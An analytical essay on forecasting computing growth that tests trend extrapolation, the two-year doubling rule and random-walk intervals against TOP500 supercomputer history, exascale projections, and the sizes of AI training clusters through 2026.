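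Strohmaier and colleagues gave an example in 2015. Performance on the TOP500 list grew about 1,000-fold every 11 years before 2008, but at the slower pace after 2008 it would grow only about 100-fold. A forecast that extended the old trend from 2008 would therefore have been ten times too high after 11 years. Growth then fell below the new trend as well. The 500th machine's performance rose from 165 teraflop/s in mid-2015 to 2.86 petaflop/s in November 2026, which is 17-fold in a little over 11 years, and the No. 1 machine's performance rose 65-fold.

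Total performance can also grow steadily while the sources of that growth change. Kogge and Resnick (2013), in *Yearly Update*, averaged the performance of the ten fastest machines of each year and found growth of about 1.8x a year both before and after 2004. Yet around that year, as Dennard scaling ended, clock speeds stopped rising and the number of cores per chip began to grow 1.3x a year. A forecaster who knew this in 2004 might have predicted a slowdown and been wrong for nearly a decade. Extrapolating the total in 2012 would then have missed the slowdown of 2013, which came when the power and budgets for larger machines were running short.

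GPUs broke the trend in a different way. Peter Kogge, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, helped prepare projections for a 2008 study of future supercomputers by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. They covered machines with powerful commodity processors and machines with many small, slow ones. *Using the TOP500 to Trace and Project Technology and Architecture Trends* (Kogge and Dysart, 2011) added a third class that the projections had not included, which combined ordinary processors with "GPU-like chips" and became the dominant design.

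The AI investment boom is the trend break that matters most for the two-year rule, and no one could have predicted it from the TOP500 record. The boom changed how many chips companies buy, whereas Farmer and Lafond's method forecasts the cost of one unit of a product. Applying the method to clusters combines the fairly regular improvement of chips with the decisions of a few rich companies.

Forecasts can also be based on production instead of time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles, so a surge in production speeds up the forecast decline. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two approaches and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors went in the same direction and were about equally large. Wright's law is therefore a weak independent check on a time-based forecast.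 The comparison is less informative about a production boom, because the two approaches give nearly the same forecast whenever production grows steadily.

A trend can suddenly speed up or slow down, and trends measured during a surge seem especially unlikely to last. OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, but growth slowed sharply soon after it published that figure.

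### The forecasts of an exaflop machine

Supercomputer designers spent over a decade forecasting when the first exaflop machine would arrive and how much power it would need, so their forecasts are a good test. DARPA's goal was a peak of 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 megawatts, or 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

Early projections made the power goal look out of reach. According to Benhari and colleagues, Kogge and Dysart's projections ran to 2024 and implied that only machines with GPU-like chips would reach an exaflop, using up to 100 megawatts. EnterpriseTech's *Wu Feng Analyzes Green500 Data to Find a Path to Exascale Computing* (2013) reported that the first exaflop machine was due sometime in 2018, and that even 100 megawatts seemed a distant goal. Feng analyzed the efficiency records and found that the typical machine's efficiency had improved very little or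 very slowly.

Frontier passed an exaflop on Linpack in 2022, four years later than projected. It needed about 21 megawatts, so the power estimate was almost five times too high.

The random walk would also have predicted exascale too early. The top speed had grown about 250-fold in the eight years to November 2012, from 70.7 teraflop/s to 17.6 petaflop/s. Extending that average growth rate by six years gives 1.1 exaflop/s for November 2018. The actual leader, Summit, reached 143.5 petaflop/s, about an eighth of that. The 90% interval would have run from roughly 100 petaflop/s to 12 exaflop/s, so Summit's speed was just inside it. The formula gave about a 7% chance of a result that low.

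The two errors have the same cause. Summit achieved 14.7 gigaflop/s per watt, so an exaflop machine with the same efficiency would have drawn 68 megawatts in 2018. At Summit's price per unit of speed, it would have cost about $1.4 billion. Kogge and Dysart's "up to 100 megawatts" was therefore a reasonable estimate for a machine built on the planned date, but nobody would pay for one. The US Department of Energy waited for more efficient chips instead, and in 2022 it got an exaflop machine that drew a fifth of the projected power and cost about $600 million.

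Forecasts of efficiency were more accurate. Slides from Virginia Tech, made while Tianhe-2 led the list, noted that a 20-megawatt exaflop machine would need 30 times Tianhe-2's speed with only 1.12 times its power. They compared this with Koomey's law, the observation that computing per unit of energy doubles about every 1.57 years. Efficiency had to rise 26-fold, or 4.7 doublings, which would have taken until the end of 2020 at that pace. Frontier arrived 18 months later. That is a small error over nine years, and it fits the pattern that improvements in chips are easier to predict than purchases of machines.

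The claim about GPU-like chips held through 2024, as far as the list shows. But in 2026 LineShine reached two exaflops using only CPUs, drawing 42 megawatts.

### Projected and actual AI clusters

The two-year rule is easy to test on AI clusters because the leading machines of 2019 and 2024 are natural starting points. The table also includes the growth rate of 2.5x a year measured by Pilz and colleagues. Cluster performance is in H100-equivalents, except where the table gives a growth factor.

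| Start | Target date | Method | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, June 2019 | March 2025 | Two-year rule | 7x to 24x | 57x |
| Summit, June 2019 | March 2025 | 2.5x a year | 194x | 57x |
| Colossus, September 2024 (100,000) | September 2026 | Two-year rule | 200,000 to 300,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Colossus, September 2024 (100,000) | September 2026 | 2.5x a year | 625,000 | about 1.1 million |
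| Colossus, March 2025 (200,000) | June 2026 | Two-year rule | 310,000 to 400,000 | 760,000 |
| Colossus, March 2025 (200,000) | June 2026 | Pilz and colleagues | 500,000 | 760,000 |

Projections that assumed performance doubles every two years were too low every time. They were too low by a factor of about 2 to 2.5 over the 15 months from March 2025, about 4 to 5.5 over the two years from September 2024, and 2.4 to 8 when projected from Summit.

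At its upper end, the rule does worse when projected from 2024 than from 2019, because Summit was unusually large for its time. Starting from such a large machine also makes a rate of 2.5x a year overshoot badly, though nobody could have measured that rate in 2019. The end date matters just as much, because the rule still held in June 2024 and failed only with Colossus.

Only the last row tests a published forecast. Pilz and colleagues projected 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026, and at the end of May Meta's Prometheus had 760,000, according to Epoch AI. The projection was slightly low even for its own trend, because it equals one year's growth from the March 2025 figure of 200,000. Growth of 2.5x a year over the full 15 months would give about 630,000. Pilz and colleagues also warned that the growth rate for company clusters alone would give higher figures. At 3.0x a year, the rate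 they found for the largest company clusters in their fastest number format, the projection would have been 790,000. Some of the match between that figure and Prometheus is luck, since Colossus 2 had probably raised the record to about 1.1 million by July.

The difference in number formats does not explain the gap between the two sources. Pilz and colleagues made their projection in FP16 and Epoch AI counts in FP8, but the H100 and Blackwell both run FP8 at twice their FP16 speed, so a Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s in either format. The format will matter once Rubin fills large sites, because one Rubin GPU counts as 4.0 H100s in FP16 and 8.8 in FP8. A more serious mismatch is that Epoch AI measures whole data centers, which may hold several separate clusters. If the largest cluster in June 2026 filled only two-thirds of the largest site, the projection by Pilz and colleagues was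 exactly right.

A forecaster can also skip trends and add up what companies are building. Epoch AI's data from June 2026 included projections for the following months, which its November update makes it possible to check:

| Site | H100-equivalents projected in June | Estimate on November 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 million | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 | 818,000 |
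| Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 | 769,000 |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million | 770,000 |

Three of the five projections were within 4%, one was 30% too high and one was about 25% too low. Epoch AI made both the projections and the later estimates used to check them, and some of the changes may be corrections to old estimates. Another site, QTS Cedar Rapids, was due to have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November but isn't among the five largest by power in the update, so it is probably late. Even so, no trend is nearly as accurate. The method's weakness is that it stops in early 2028, when the construction projects end.

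### How wide the interval for AI clusters should be

Epoch AI also publishes a 90% prediction interval for its trend of 3.3x a year. For January 2028, the trend line is at about 5.3 million H100-equivalents and the top of the interval is 7.6 million, so the bottom should be around 3.7 million. That is a narrow range for a forecast based on less than two years of data.

The fitted line's forecast interval is narrow because the line is fitted to logarithms and shocks don't accumulate around it. In a random walk, they do. Sampled every six months from September 2024, the record was 100,000, 200,000, 300,000, 490,000 and about 1.1 million. Average growth is again 3.3x a year, and σ is 0.18 per half-year. The random walk's central forecast for January 2028 is 5.4 million, almost the same as the fitted line's, but its interval is wider, from 2.2 million to 14 million.

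Over two years, to September 2028, the random walk gives growth of 11x, with an interval of 3.2x to 38x. The two-year rule's 2x to 3x falls just below that range. So even allowing for error, the recent record of AI clusters is hard to reconcile with the rule, provided the boom continues. Over four years the interval runs from 14x to about 1,000x. The upper half of that range is physically unrealistic, since growth of just 53x would already need about 13 gigawatts at one site. The random walk doesn't rule out such growth because it uses only past growth and ignores limits on power.

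### Where chips themselves may stop improving

Every version of the hardware pace assumes that chips will keep getting better. Epoch AI's 2022 forecast, *Predicting GPU Performance*, estimates when that might end for GPUs built from today's kind of transistor. It used data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained nearly all the progress. Smaller transistors leave room for more cores, which can do more operations at once.

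Transistor size and core count both have limits. Transistors can't shrink below roughly the size of an atom, and long before that they leak current and become hard to manufacture reliably. In the model, the hard limit is 0.7 nanometers, but shrinking could plausibly stop at any size up to about 3 nanometers. After that, designers can still add cores by making each one from fewer transistors. Cores in the data had as few as about 600,000 transistors, but GPUs used for machine learning had at least 2.4 million per core.

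Epoch AI ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the limits. In the median run, transistors stopped shrinking around 2030 and cores reached their minimum size around 2033. The performance plateau began between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32. A 2022 industry roadmap similarly projected that shrinking would slow and level off around 2028. Intel was more optimistic and projected 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by about 2030.

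The earliest date in the forecast is 2027, so it's too early to judge it. In 2022 the H100 reached 67 teraFLOP/s in FP32, two-thirds of the bottom of the predicted range. If FP32 speed grows 1.28x to 1.51x a year from there, the rates found for AI chips in general and for NVIDIA's data-center GPUs, it will reach the top of the range between 2029 and 2033. That timing would be consistent with the forecast, but also with there being no plateau.

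The model doesn't cover most GPU developments since 2022. It describes ordinary cores in FP32 and leaves out tensor cores, which do most AI training. It also ignores 3D-stacked chips, and the paper presenting it argues that larger chips would make little difference to the limit. Yet the FP8 speed of an NVIDIA GPU grew 8.8-fold from the H100 to Rubin, largely because each GPU now has two dies and handles low-precision numbers better. FP16 speed per die only doubled in those four years, about 1.2x a year. This could be an early sign of the slowdown the model predicts, or it could reflect NVIDIA's decision to devote its transistors to FP8.

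Gains from packaging and shorter number formats can hide a plateau in transistors for some years, but the gains from shorter formats will run out. Putting more dies in each package helps a builder with a fixed number of GPUs, but it helps one with a fixed power supply only if each die also does more work per watt. So a forecast of 2x to 3x every two years for a fixed budget or power supply has much weaker support after about 2030, regardless of the record up to 2026.

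### The horizon each method supports

How far ahead is too far depends on how large an error the user can accept. Suppose a forecast is useful while its 90% interval stays within a factor of three in either direction, so that a forecast of 10 could turn out to be anything from 3.3 to 30. The random walk then gives a horizon for each trend:

| Trend | Record | Error passes threefold after | Error after four years |
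|---|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data center | 4 half-year steps | 1.7 years | 8.4x |
| No. 1 supercomputer | 4 two-year steps | 2.1 years | 5.3x |
| AI chips, speed per dollar | 15 yearly steps | 2.5 to 4.5 years | 2.8x to 4.2x |

The last row uses growth of 1.4x a year and a σ of 0.28 taken from Farmer and Lafond's line. The shorter horizon assumes squared errors twice as large as the simple formula gives, as they were in their historical tests.

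The trend for AI chips can be trusted furthest ahead because it has the longest record; the yearly shocks are about the same size in all three calculations. This longer horizon is the best argument for building a forecast on the hardware pace, but the forecast is precise only about chips. A planner who expects to replace 1,000 GPUs with 1,000 newer ones on a similar budget can use it four years ahead with some confidence.

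The list of sites under construction is the best guide to the largest AI cluster until early 2028. The AI cluster trend is useful for about the same period, mostly for checking whether the list has missed something. After that, neither the fast trend nor the two-year rule has much support from its own record, and a forecast for 2030 depends more on assumptions about money and power than on any growth rate measured so far.
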